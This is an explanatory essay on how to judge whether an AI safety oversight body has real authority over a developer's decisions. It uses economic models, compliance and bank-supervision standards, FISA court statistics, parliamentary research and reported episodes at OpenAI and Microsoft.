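# How to tell whether an AI safety oversight body has real authority

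## What separates real authority from formal authority

Companies that develop advanced AI submit some of their safety decisions to review, such as whether to release a model, whether to continue a training run, and whether the safeguards on a new capability are strong enough. An oversight body is a person or group, inside or outside the company, whose job is to review these decisions. Its formal authority is the right to decide, as set out in a charter, contract or law. Its real authority is its effective influence over what the company does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is the standard treatment of this distinction in economics. It starts from the familiar observation that shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.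 Outsiders can often read an oversight body's charter, but they have to infer how much influence it has.

OpenAI's board of directors used one of the strongest formal powers in a company when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday OpenAI had announced his return and agreed to restructure part of the board, according to DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023). In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff that the new initial board was Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO*, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman was formally reinstated on 29 November, twelve days after the dismissal, according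 to Metz's *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (2023).

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman and used it, but they could not make the decision last. Most of the company's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. This single episode is limited evidence, since dismissing a chief executive is rare and drastic, and ordinary oversight consists mostly of approving or amending what others propose. Still, it shows that, at a minimum, a decision made with a formal power must last before it counts as evidence of real authority.

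### The kinds of oversight body

An internal review group is closest to the work. Its members are employees who examine a model or a training run and advise the executives who want to go ahead with it. A board committee is a group of directors who exercise some of the board's powers, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A trust holds rights over a company for a stated purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can elect directors, so it has only indirect control over any single release. Outside evaluators test models under an agreement with the developer, and they can usually report their findings but not forbid a release. An auditor checks a company or a system against predetermined criteria. A regulator acts under law and may be able to compel disclosure or impose penalties.

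Terms such as "auditor" and "internal audit" are used loosely. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, counts METR, an organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as an auditor, but notes that METR regards itself as a research organisation. In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a specific team that evaluates the company's risk management and reports to the board, independently of senior management. Elsewhere, people use the term for any audit that a company carries out on itself.

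Schuett places internal audit in the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The people who provide the product form the first line and bear ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. A second line of specialists assists, monitors and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board an independent opinion on whether the arrangement works. External auditors and supervisory authorities are outside the company and even more independent.

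An overseer needs access to information as well as independence. A company can't easily pressure a regulator, but the regulator may see only what the company files. An internal group has easier access to test results, but its budget may depend on the executives whose plans it reviews. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture even an internal audit function. The type of body is therefore only a partial guide to its authority, and two committees with identical charters can differ greatly in influence.

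### The Aghion–Tirole model

Aghion and Tirole attribute that difference to information. A principal, such as a board, holds the right to decide, and an agent, such as management, looks into the options and recommends one. In AI oversight, the principal is the overseer and the agent is the party it oversees, usually the company's management or a development team.

Several projects are available, and at first they look identical to both the overseer and the party it oversees. Each side would do so badly from at least one of them that neither would choose a project without knowing more. Both investigate. The overseen party learns what every project would bring with probability *e*, and otherwise learns nothing. The overseer becomes informed with probability *E*. Investigation takes effort, and the last gains in certainty take the most.

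An informed overseer picks the project she likes best, whatever the recommendation. An uninformed overseer approves any recommendation she receives, because in the model an average recommendation is worth more to her than no project, and choosing blindly could be worse. The overseen party then has real authority without any formal authority. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the overseer is informed and *e* is the probability that the overseen party is. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

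Suppose that the overseen party nearly always understands its own project, with *e* = 0.9. The chances are then as follows.

| Overseer's chance of being informed (*E*) | Overseer decides | Overseen party decides | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The right to decide is the same in both rows, but the overseen party has in effect chosen 78% of the projects that go ahead when *E* is 0.2 and 28% when *E* is 0.7.

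The example holds *e* fixed, but in the full model *e* falls as *E* rises, because people put less effort into their proposals when they expect an informed superior to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole treat this as a drawback, and they show that a firm can do best with an overloaded superior who leaves subordinates room for initiative. That conclusion does not fully apply to safety review, whose purpose is control. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the monitoring of conduct that both sides know in advance to be wrong, such as embezzlement, where more checking always improves behaviour. Safety review deals with both kinds of problem, since some failures plainly break a rule and others involve judgements that reviewers and developers have to work out together.

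The model also shows why a count of vetoes can mislead. In its simplest version, there are two serious projects, and α is the probability that both sides prefer the same one. The overseer overrules a recommendation only when both sides are informed and their preferences differ, which has probability *Ee*(1 − α). With *E* = 0.7, *e* = 0.9 and α = 0.9, she controls most decisions but overrules only 6.3% of the time because she mostly agrees with the company. An overseer who is informed only 10% of the time, and whose preferences match the company's only 30% of the time, has the same veto rate (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 6.3%), even though she approves almost everything without understanding it.

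Formal authority can be useful even to an overseer who starts with no information. Aghion and Tirole note that automatic approval follows from their assumption that the overseer would rather have a project she likes less than none at all. They sketch a variant in which one of the plausible projects would do her real harm. If the overseen party holds evidence that she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until she has seen enough to rule that project out. A safety body that withholds approval by default can obtain information in the same way, but it needs evidence it can check for itself and members who are willing to keep withholding approval as a launch date approaches.

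### What determines whether the overseer is informed

In the model, an overseer keeps investigating until the expected benefit of a little more effort no longer outweighs the effort itself. That benefit is (1 − α*e*)*B*, where *B* is the value to her of her preferred project. It rises with the stakes and falls with trust. With *e* = 0.9, an overseer who expects to agree with the company half the time (α = 0.5) has nearly three times as much incentive to investigate as one who expects to agree 90% of the time (α = 0.9). A body that trusts the company will therefore tend to know less about it, even though that trust may well be justified.

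A superior overloaded with subordinates finds it harder to investigate each proposal, so she learns less about it and ends up endorsing projects she would have rejected with more time. Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve this. When several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each has a reason to leave the investigating to the others, and the group can end up less informed than a single overseer would be. Whether it does depends on how quickly additional effort becomes harder for each of them.

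Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider an overseer who can start investigating only after a proposal arrives, while every day of delay costs money. The shorter the project's useful life, the less thoroughly she investigates, and if she trusts the proposer enough, she approves without checking. Their example is a company director who waits for the annual report and then has time only to accept it. They also suggest, without working it out formally, that someone with a proposal the overseer would dislike may gain by submitting it late. An alert overseer would treat lateness as a warning and look harder.

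A body that reviews a project after it has started must also consider the damage that reversing it would do. The body will overrule the project only when leaving it alone would do more damage, so it will allow smaller problems that it would have stopped beforehand.

The overseen party partly controls the overseer's access, since it can make investigation easier by sharing what it knows. Let β be the fraction of its full benefit that the overseen party can expect if the overseer's favourite project goes ahead, and let *e* be the probability that the overseen party is itself well informed. Aghion and Tirole show that it gains from a better informed overseer only if β is greater than *e*. If *e* is 0.9, β must be above 0.9. So a company that understands its own systems well, and whose aims differ even modestly from the overseer's, does better by leaving the overseer's work difficult. It can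 do this without lying, for example by handing over a summary and providing the logs only when asked.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an informed overseer always acts on what she knows, and her decision always holds. Real overseers may hold back to protect their careers. Suppose the members of a review board are informed 70% of the time but act on their knowledge only half of that time because they fear losing their posts. Their effective share of decisions drops from 0.70 to 0.35, and if they approve the recommendation whenever they hold back, the overseen party's share rises from 0.27 to 0.585. Protection against dismissal might help such a board a good deal, while more briefings would do little.

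The model also assumes that the overseer ranks above the party it oversees. In AI governance, the overseer often depends on that party, because executives appoint the internal review group and a developer chooses which outside evaluator to invite back. In the model, the overseer chooses among several projects, whereas a safety body usually receives one proposal and can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.

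Aghion and Tirole deliberately leave out resignation because, in their basic model, the superior's decision never leaves the subordinate worse off than having no project. They note that the right to quit becomes important once the superior's preferred decision can hurt the subordinate badly. This was OpenAI's situation in November 2023. The employees had other jobs to go to, and their threat to quit outweighed a vote that the directors were entitled to cast.

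### Why companies keep ceremonial structures

Ceremonial oversight is review that takes place as described but changes nothing in what the company does. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers an explanation for why it persists despite the time and money it takes. Organisations adopt many formal structures because the people around them expect it, whether or not the structures help with the work. Having the expected office or committee makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings in money, staff and the benefit of the doubt. But the committee might also get in the way of the work, so the organisation lets it meet while the work carries on separately, and nobody looks too closely at whether one affects the other.

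Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, described a related pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), with Britain as his main case. As auditing spread into public services, auditors tended to check an organisation's systems of control more than the activity those systems were supposed to control. An organisation could satisfy them by keeping good records of its procedures. Power also saw the opposite danger, that audits would make the work worse because people would aim to do well on the audit's measures.

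A company can set up a safety committee in good faith, benefit from the reassurance it gives customers and recruits, and still never let it stop anything. From outside, this looks much like the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe, because in both cases the committee approves nearly everything. The difference may appear when the committee asks for more staff or direct access to data. A company that wants review to work has reason to grant the request, while one that mainly wants the committee to exist has reason to refuse, or to agree and then delay.

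### Tests that officials already use

American prosecutors have to tell real authority from formal authority whenever a company under criminal investigation points to its compliance department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them questions for judging whether such a department is effective or merely a "paper program". The Justice Department first published it in 2017 and updated it on 23 September 2024 (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*). It was still guiding assessments in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential*.

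The US Justice Department's "Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs" has prosecutors ask whether deals have been "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized as a result of compliance concerns", which is very close to a test of real authority. Prosecutors also ask about the conditions for influence, including whether management has denied requests for resources and on what grounds, whether compliance staff can get the relevant data, whether they report directly to anyone on the board, and whether senior managers sit in when they do. If a company has outsourced the work, prosecutors ask how much access the outside firm has to company information. The same question applies to outside evaluators of AI models.

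The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) already included the question about stopped deals. In the 2024 text, the Department added a question about whether the technology a company uses to find market opportunities outstrips the technology it gives to the people who look for risks. It also expanded the question about obstacles that limit access to data to include obstacles that delay it.

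The Department says it uses no rigid formula, and it warns prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself prove that a compliance programme was ineffective. Likewise, a serious AI incident does not by itself prove that an overseer lacked real authority, because the overseer may have had it and made a reasonable mistake. Prosecutors are also in a much stronger position than an outsider, since they can offer a company better terms in return for candour and threaten it with charges.

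Bank supervisors use a stricter standard called "effective challenge". It was central to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing errors in the statistical models banks use to measure risk and guide business decisions. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the idea. The agencies define effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to get things changed. By this definition, a reviewer who finds a flaw but cannot get anyone to fix it has not provided effective challenge.

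The agencies add that the quality of a bank's checks on its models depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. In urgent cases, they allow a bank to use a model before review is complete, but say that sound practice is then to tell those affected about the model's limitations and to consider limiting its use.

AI developers do not have to meet this standard. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, do not enforce it as a rule even for those banks, and excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. The guidance is still useful as a definition because it makes the power to bring about change part of review.

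### Five signs of real authority

Aghion and Tirole thought real authority was hard to measure. They suggested using questionnaires, checking who benefits from decisions, finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. They warned that the count needs to be corrected for self-censorship, because people drop proposals they expect to be rejected. The equivalent in oversight is anticipatory compliance, where the overseen party makes changes before review because it expects an objection. An oversight body whose objections are feared may therefore issue few vetoes.

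An assessment therefore needs several signs of whether the body could know enough, whether its members were free to object, and whether their objections had any effect. A determined outsider can check five such signs.

- Blocked or changed decisions: does review alter what the company does?
- Dissent: can members who see a problem object on the record and keep their positions?
- Remediation, the correction of problems that a review has found: do findings lead to repairs, or only to reports?
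- Review time against complexity: did the reviewers have enough qualified hours to understand what they approved?
- Access to raw information, such as logs, test outputs and the testimony of staff: does the body examine the system itself, or only the company's summary of it?

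## Which decisions the body can stop, and which ones reach it

An assessor can begin with the documents that establish the body and its powers. These may include a charter, the company's bylaws, a contract with an outside evaluator, and the company's safety framework, which is its published policy for handling the most serious risks. The assessor then has to estimate how many of the company's risky decisions come before the body, because even a firm veto does little if most of them never reach it.

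### Listing the body's powers

An oversight body may be able to advise, delay or veto. If it can only advise, management can proceed against its recommendation. If it can delay, it can hold a decision until it gets the time or information it asked for, which can be a serious power when a launch date is worth a lot of money. If it can veto, the company needs its approval to proceed.

| Question for the documents | Wording that leaves the body weak |
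|---|---|
| What can it do to a decision? | It "reviews" or "makes recommendations" |
| What happens if it gives no answer? | The company may proceed after a fixed period |
| Who can override it? | Executives may decide without it when they think it necessary |
| Who appoints, pays and removes its members? | The executives whose decisions it reviews |
| Who defines its scope? | Management decides which matters are significant enough to refer |
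| Can it open a review itself? | It considers only what others submit |
| Who can change these rules? | Management, without notice or explanation |

Whether silence counts as consent matters most when the body is overloaded. If it does, a backlog lets launches go ahead without review. If the company needs a signed approval instead, the backlog delays the launch, which gives management a reason to give the body more staff. Management also never has to overrule a body if it can decide what the body sees, so control of scope is easy to underrate.

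Laws on access to government documents contain many examples of these clauses. In many countries, a commissioner or ombudsman hears appeals when an official refuses to release a document. The RTI Rating, which scores these laws by country, gives two points if the appeal body's decisions are binding, one if they are partly binding and none if they are not. Malta gets one point because its commissioner's order has no effect once the prime minister certifies that the document is exempt. Iran also gets one because its commission's resolutions bind only after the president approves them. Trinidad and Tobago gets none because a public authority there must consider the ombudsman's recommendations but can decide how far to follow them.

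A word like "binding" can also cover very different remedies. In Antigua and Barbuda, a court treats failure to carry out the commissioner's decision as contempt. In Afghanistan, the commission may notify the competent authorities in writing, yet both countries get full marks. For an AI company, the assessor should therefore ask what would happen if management ignored a refusal, and who could go to court or to the shareholders.

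The rating covers only the law. Russia and Yemen get two points and Finland gets none, though few people would say that Russian and Yemeni officials hand over documents more readily than Finnish ones. New Zealand loses a point for an override that, according to the raters' expert, no government has ever used. Some of the rating's readings of the law are also questionable. Norway gets full marks, although the article quoted in its entry only entitles the ombudsman to express an opinion. An inventory of an AI oversight body's powers has the same limits, and the assessor should keep the exact wording beside each judgement so others can check it.

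### What AI companies have written down

Stelling, Murray and colleagues carried out this kind of inventory for twelve AI companies in the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company's framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

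Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion would have scored 75%. The companies described how they make decisions more fully than who could stop them. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

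Few of the 12 companies had a board risk committee. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on this measure, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored well because of a provision that lets its Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse decisions. Naver's framework leaves the final decision to the board or its risk management committee.

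These two scores are less impressive given the same companies' results on related criteria. Naver scored 10% for reporting risks to senior managers and the board, so its directors have the final say but few documented ways to learn about the risks they are deciding on. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results and recommends next steps, scored 90% as an advisory committee but 50% for its power to challenge management, partly because, under the framework, "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation".

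A score of 90% for a committee means that the company has described one well, and doesn't measure how often the committee prevails. Stelling and colleagues say that a company may do more or less than it publishes, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent auditing. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published account of a model and its tests) despite committing to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a framework contains a process without judging its quality. A company could earn credit for hiring outside auditors and then pick ones who lack expertise or independence.

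The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati technology company G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall. The researchers disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every score.

The documents also change. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils with a role in governance, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues had scored. When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024, it made recommendations to the full board and its members included the chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024). An assessor should use the version in force when the company made the decision being assessed, and compare it with the previous one.

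### Estimating coverage

Coverage is the share of consequential decisions that reach the body before the company carries them out. To estimate it, the assessor lists the decisions that carried risk over some period, such as a year, and marks the ones the body reviewed in time. The list should include at least:

- starting or greatly enlarging a training run
- giving staff, or the company's own automated systems, the use of a new model
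- releasing a model to customers or the public
- weakening, removing or replacing a safeguard
- signing a contract that commits the company to supply a model or to meet a deadline.

Contracts are easy to forget, but they can put pressure on a safety review. If the company has already promised a customer a model by March, blocking it after a February review could break the agreement.

The assessor should decide which decisions count as consequential before looking at the body's records, and may otherwise just count whatever the body reviewed. One workable rule is to include any decision that gives a system more users, permissions or capability, or that removes a protection. The assessor also needs a rule for whether related decisions count separately, such as when a company launches one model in five products on the same day, and should apply it equally to reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

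Suppose a company tells the public, truthfully, that its safety board reviews every release. The full list for the year might look like this.

| Type of decision | Taken | Reviewed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 6 | 0 |
| New internal uses | 12 | 0 |
| External releases | 10 | 10 |
| Changes to safeguards | 8 | 0 |
| Contracts | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

The board reviews all ten releases, which are 25% of the 40 consequential decisions. If it changed four of them, it would be an active reviewer, but it would have changed only 10% of the consequential decisions. If three of the ten reviews finished after launch, its coverage of consequential decisions would fall to 7 in 40, or 17.5%.

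A plain count treats every decision as equally risky, which is rarely true. If each release carried three times the risk of any other decision, the board would cover half the total risk (30 of 60 units). If each new internal use carried three times the risk of any other decision, it would cover about 16% (10 of 64). Nobody can measure these weights precisely, so it is better to give the range and explain the assumption behind each end than to report a single figure.

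An outsider's estimate will also tend to be too high. Releases and some contracts are public, but training runs and internal uses usually are not. Someone who saw only the releases and contracts in this example would count 10 reviews for 14 decisions and report coverage of 71%. An honest assessor would list the types of decision that outsiders cannot count and treat the visible figure as doubtful until the company supplies the rest.

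### Why internal use is so often missing

The most common gap in an oversight body's reach is probably internal use, although companies disclose too little for outsiders to count the cases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. The paper argues that the most advanced systems will always exist first inside the companies that build them, and reports that governance of this stage appeared to be absent.

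Part of the reason is that companies have built review around release. A release has a date, an announcement and customers who may complain, so it is a natural point to require approval. Internal use often has no such point. A few engineers try a model, another team asks for access, and someone connects it to the company's code. Each step looks minor, and by the time a board reviews the model for release, the company may have been using it for months. The internal version may also have had different permissions and fewer safeguards than the one customers will get, in which case the board is reviewing a different system from the one already in use.

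Companies also have commercial reasons to keep AI systems internal. Stix and colleagues point out that AI companies can use their best models to automate their own research, where skilled labour is scarcest, and that a company with a lead could widen it this way. They expect some companies to hold back external releases for competitive advantage and to use some systems only internally for as long as they are in service. A body that reviews only external releases would never review those systems.

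How a charter defines "deployment" may determine, without anyone noticing, whether the body reviews internal uses of AI. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union. They concluded that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of the texts, and that a few definitions expressly included internal use. If a company's safety body reviews "deployments", the assessor should ask for the company's definition and for an example of an internal use that the body has considered.

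The law has since closed some of the gap, at least formally. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish frameworks that cover internal deployment, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. They add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A published framework may also leave every internal decision to the executives. Stix and colleagues propose going further, with a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a team to help enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review.

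### When a decision goes around the body

Coverage can also fall because of bypass, when the company carries out a decision within the body's scope without review. If the board in the example above had missed two of its ten releases, its scope would still be 25% of decisions but its coverage would be 20%. The board would have needed a way to discover launches that nobody had submitted, because a wider charter would not have caught those two.

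The closest reported case is the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or downstream deployment, and used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting of OpenAI's directors in winter 2022. Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. This would be a bypass only if OpenAI released the other two without approval. As it stands, the claim is stronger evidence that the directors relied on management to tell them what the safety body had decided,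 and that management misinformed them.

The summary also describes a GPT-4 test that Microsoft ran in India without the joint board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, relaying a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. It also reports that a director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting, which would mean that the people responsible for overseeing OpenAI found out by chance.

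The evidence that the Indian test was a bypass is fairly strong, since Microsoft reportedly conceded the main fact, but it is much less clear who was responsible for the directors not knowing. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor, in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", which does not rule out a later test with GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that a Microsoft spokesman denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, and that the company confirmed they had after the New Yorker published its investigation. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. The reports are also hard to reconcile on what Altman knew. He is said to have kept the test from the directors,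 yet Madhyamam also reports that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time.

A further allegation, about the later model GPT-4 Turbo, has weaker support. Piedmont Exedra reported that at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer claimed Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. An expert witness said a board could not accept such conduct, but he answered on the assumption that the lawyer's facts were true. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict alone does not establish whether anyone reviewed the model.

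An assessor can look for bypasses by comparing two lists that different people keep, such as the engineers' record of when each model first reached users and the safety body's record of what it approved and when. Any launch on the engineers' list without an earlier approval needs an explanation. The comparison should include launches by partners, since in the Indian case the company that reportedly ran the test had not built the model. The assessor can also ask the body's members how they would learn of a launch that nobody had told them about.

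## How often reviews block or change decisions

After estimating how many consequential decisions reach an oversight body, an assessor can work out its intervention rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that the body blocks, delays or changes. If a safety board reviews 20 decisions in a year, refuses one and makes the company alter three others, its intervention rate is 20%, whereas counting only refusals would give 5%.

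| Grade of intervention | Example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The board votes against releasing a model | A recorded vote, and no release afterwards |
| Delay | The board holds a release until it sees a missing test | The planned and actual dates |
| Approval with conditions | The board allows release only to vetted customers | The conditions, and proof that the company met them |
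| Withdrawal or rewriting before a ruling | The developers drop a feature after a reviewer warns that the board will object | The first draft beside the final proposal |

Withdrawals and rewrites are the hardest outcomes to document because they can happen without a vote. The Justice Department's question about deals stopped or modified over compliance concerns covers most of the ways a review can affect a decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has reportedly asked for delays.

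An assessor should report each grade separately and decide beforehand how large a change has to be to count. Requests for information need their own column, because a reviewer may ask a question and then approve the proposal unchanged.

### The US surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether federal agencies may carry out surveillance for intelligence purposes. Its judges have an undoubted power to refuse and almost never use it, so people have argued for years about whether the court is a rubber stamp. Congress set it up in 1978. It consists of eleven federal district judges, whom the Chief Justice appoints for up to seven years, and in nearly all cases they hear only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 agencies made 33,900 requests and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%, according to Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence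 Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*

The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered the charge in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the July letter, Walton (2013) described how the court handles an application. The government usually submits a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the law, often calls the government's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff lawyer passes it to the government.

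The government can then add information, amend the application, ask for a hearing, submit the application unchanged or drop it. It files the final version only after this. The official approval rate counted only final versions, so it left out applications that the government dropped because a judge was going to refuse them.

The court had just begun to track these changes. In October, Walton reported that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013. These were changes either to the information the government provided or to the powers the court granted. He did not count corrections of typing errors.

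In the official count for all of 2013, the court denied none of 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance and modified 34, according to Lawfare. Its intervention rate was therefore 0%, 2% or 24%, depending on which grades of intervention are counted. The 24% covers a shorter period and more types of request, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but changes made before the final application probably account for most of the gap.

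Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) pointed out that the court knew it was under scrutiny by 1 July, so its judges may have been stricter than usual during the three months covered by the 24.4% figure. Walton believed those months were typical and promised to tell the senators if later figures differed. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted by CIO, called the figure "practically useless" unless one knew what kind of pushback it included. Connecticut Public (2013) observed that the informal contact could also make the court look as if it was working too closely with the government's lawyers.

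Vladeck's objection is the most serious, because the 24.4% counts two very different kinds of change equally. A judge might ask for one more fact to show that the target is a foreign agent, in which case the government supplies it and the surveillance goes ahead as planned. A judge might also halve the length of the surveillance, which gives the government less than it wanted. Walton also conceded that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. His figure is good evidence that the court read the applications and got many of them changed, but much weaker evidence that it restrained surveillance.

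Since the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, official annual reports have listed how many orders the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court granted, modified and denied. An AI company could easily publish the same categories for its safety board. Readers would still need to know whether "modified" included changes to drafts, and how the company counted proposals it withdrew.

### Why an approval rate cannot settle the matter

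Clarke thought both the critics and the judges were arguing about the wrong number. He argued that the requests a court receives are not a random sample of those an agency would like to make. An application takes time, and a lawyer who keeps making losing arguments to the same few judges loses credibility with them. In an ordinary lawsuit, two sides who can foresee the result have a reason to settle. An agency that wants a warrant has nobody to settle with, so it applies only when it expects to win.

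For this to produce almost 100% approval, the agencies must be able to predict the rulings very well. Clarke argues that they can, because they have had tens of thousands of earlier requests to learn from and because the judges reveal their likely decision before the final application. The agencies can then strengthen doubtful requests or drop them. Without that warning, they would presumably still submit requests with an 80% or 90% chance of success, and the approval rate would be lower.

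Clarke then checked whether other one-sided proceedings had the same pattern. Between 1968 and 2012, American judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the person searched. The rates were somewhat lower outside law enforcement, at 90% for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases in Connecticut and 92% for requests to re-examine a patent.

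The approval rate for criminal wiretaps and delayed-notice warrants is just as high as the surveillance court's, although Clarke says the government has more to prove in those cases. This weakens the explanation given by James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, who attributed its approval rate to the low standard of proof the law requires.

They do not show that the surveillance court is strict. Clarke admits that someone could reply that the judges who approve criminal wiretaps are rubber stamps too. He also assumes that the agencies expect the court to refuse weak requests, which its critics doubt. A court could have a 100% approval rate because it approves any request, or because it is so strict and predictable that nobody brings it a weak case. Clarke concludes that people should look at what the court approves instead of how often it approves requests.

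Reviewing some approvals again can help show whether they were all due to careful proposals. *Introducing Independence to the FISC* (Chin, 2021) includes audits of approved applications among the tasks of a proposed special advocate at the surveillance court. For an AI safety board, an independent reviewer could check ten approved decisions against the original test results. If the reviewer would have refused four of them, careful proposals do not explain all of the board's approvals.

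The selection argument also applies less well to a new AI safety board than to the surveillance court. The agencies had made 33,900 requests under fairly settled rules. A company has much less to learn from if its board reviews 15 releases a year, each involving new capabilities and an untested standard. If such a board approves everything at the first attempt, with no questions or changes to the drafts, it is unlikely to be because the company predicted the board's decisions well.

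### Anticipatory compliance

Selection is one form of anticipatory compliance. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the general pattern the rule of anticipated reactions and gave it a chapter in *Man and His Government* (1963). Someone who can punish or refuse may never need to, because others adjust to what they think that person will accept. A development team might leave a risky feature out of a model because the safety board rejected something similar last year, and the board's minutes would then show an easy approval.

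Political scientists have the same problem when they try to measure the power of parliaments. The British government wins nearly every vote on its own bills, but *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament* (Russell, 2015) argues that critics who therefore consider Parliament weak focus too much on the formal decision-making stage and on visible government defeats.

*Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, follows 12 government bills through both houses of Parliament. Ministers proposed 886 amendments and got 839 passed. Everyone else proposed 3,475 and got 125 passed, but Parliament later reversed 99 of those, so on these figures people outside the government changed almost nothing.

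The researchers then grouped amendments with similar effects, to follow each idea from stage to stage, and interviewed more than 120 people involved. They found that 69% of the government's amendments had little policy substance, and that 60% of the rest followed pressure from parliamentarians outside the government. Typically, a member proposed a change and withdrew it once a minister promised to consider it, and the minister later introduced a government amendment. For the bills from 2005 to 2010, 107 of the 208 ideas that changed the law had started outside the government.

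The same method would work on a safety board's records. The assessor traces each concern a reviewer raised through later drafts, regardless of whose name is on the final change. This finds what Russell and colleagues, following the political scientist Jean Blondel, call "reactive" influence, where the government responds to something Parliament did. Blondel also described "preventive" influence, where the government acts in advance to avoid trouble. This may leave no objection to trace, so the researchers relied on interviews to find it.

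Blondel also compared legislatures by what he called their viscosity, or how strongly they resist government bills. A more viscous legislature takes longer over bills, debates them more and changes them more, even if it passes them all in the end. An assessor could measure a safety board's viscosity by counting the days between submission and approval, the questions the board asks and the changes made to proposals. This would capture resistance that a count of refusals misses. But a board may be slow because its members are busy, and proposals that the company has already trimmed to suit the board will pass quickly despite the board's influence.

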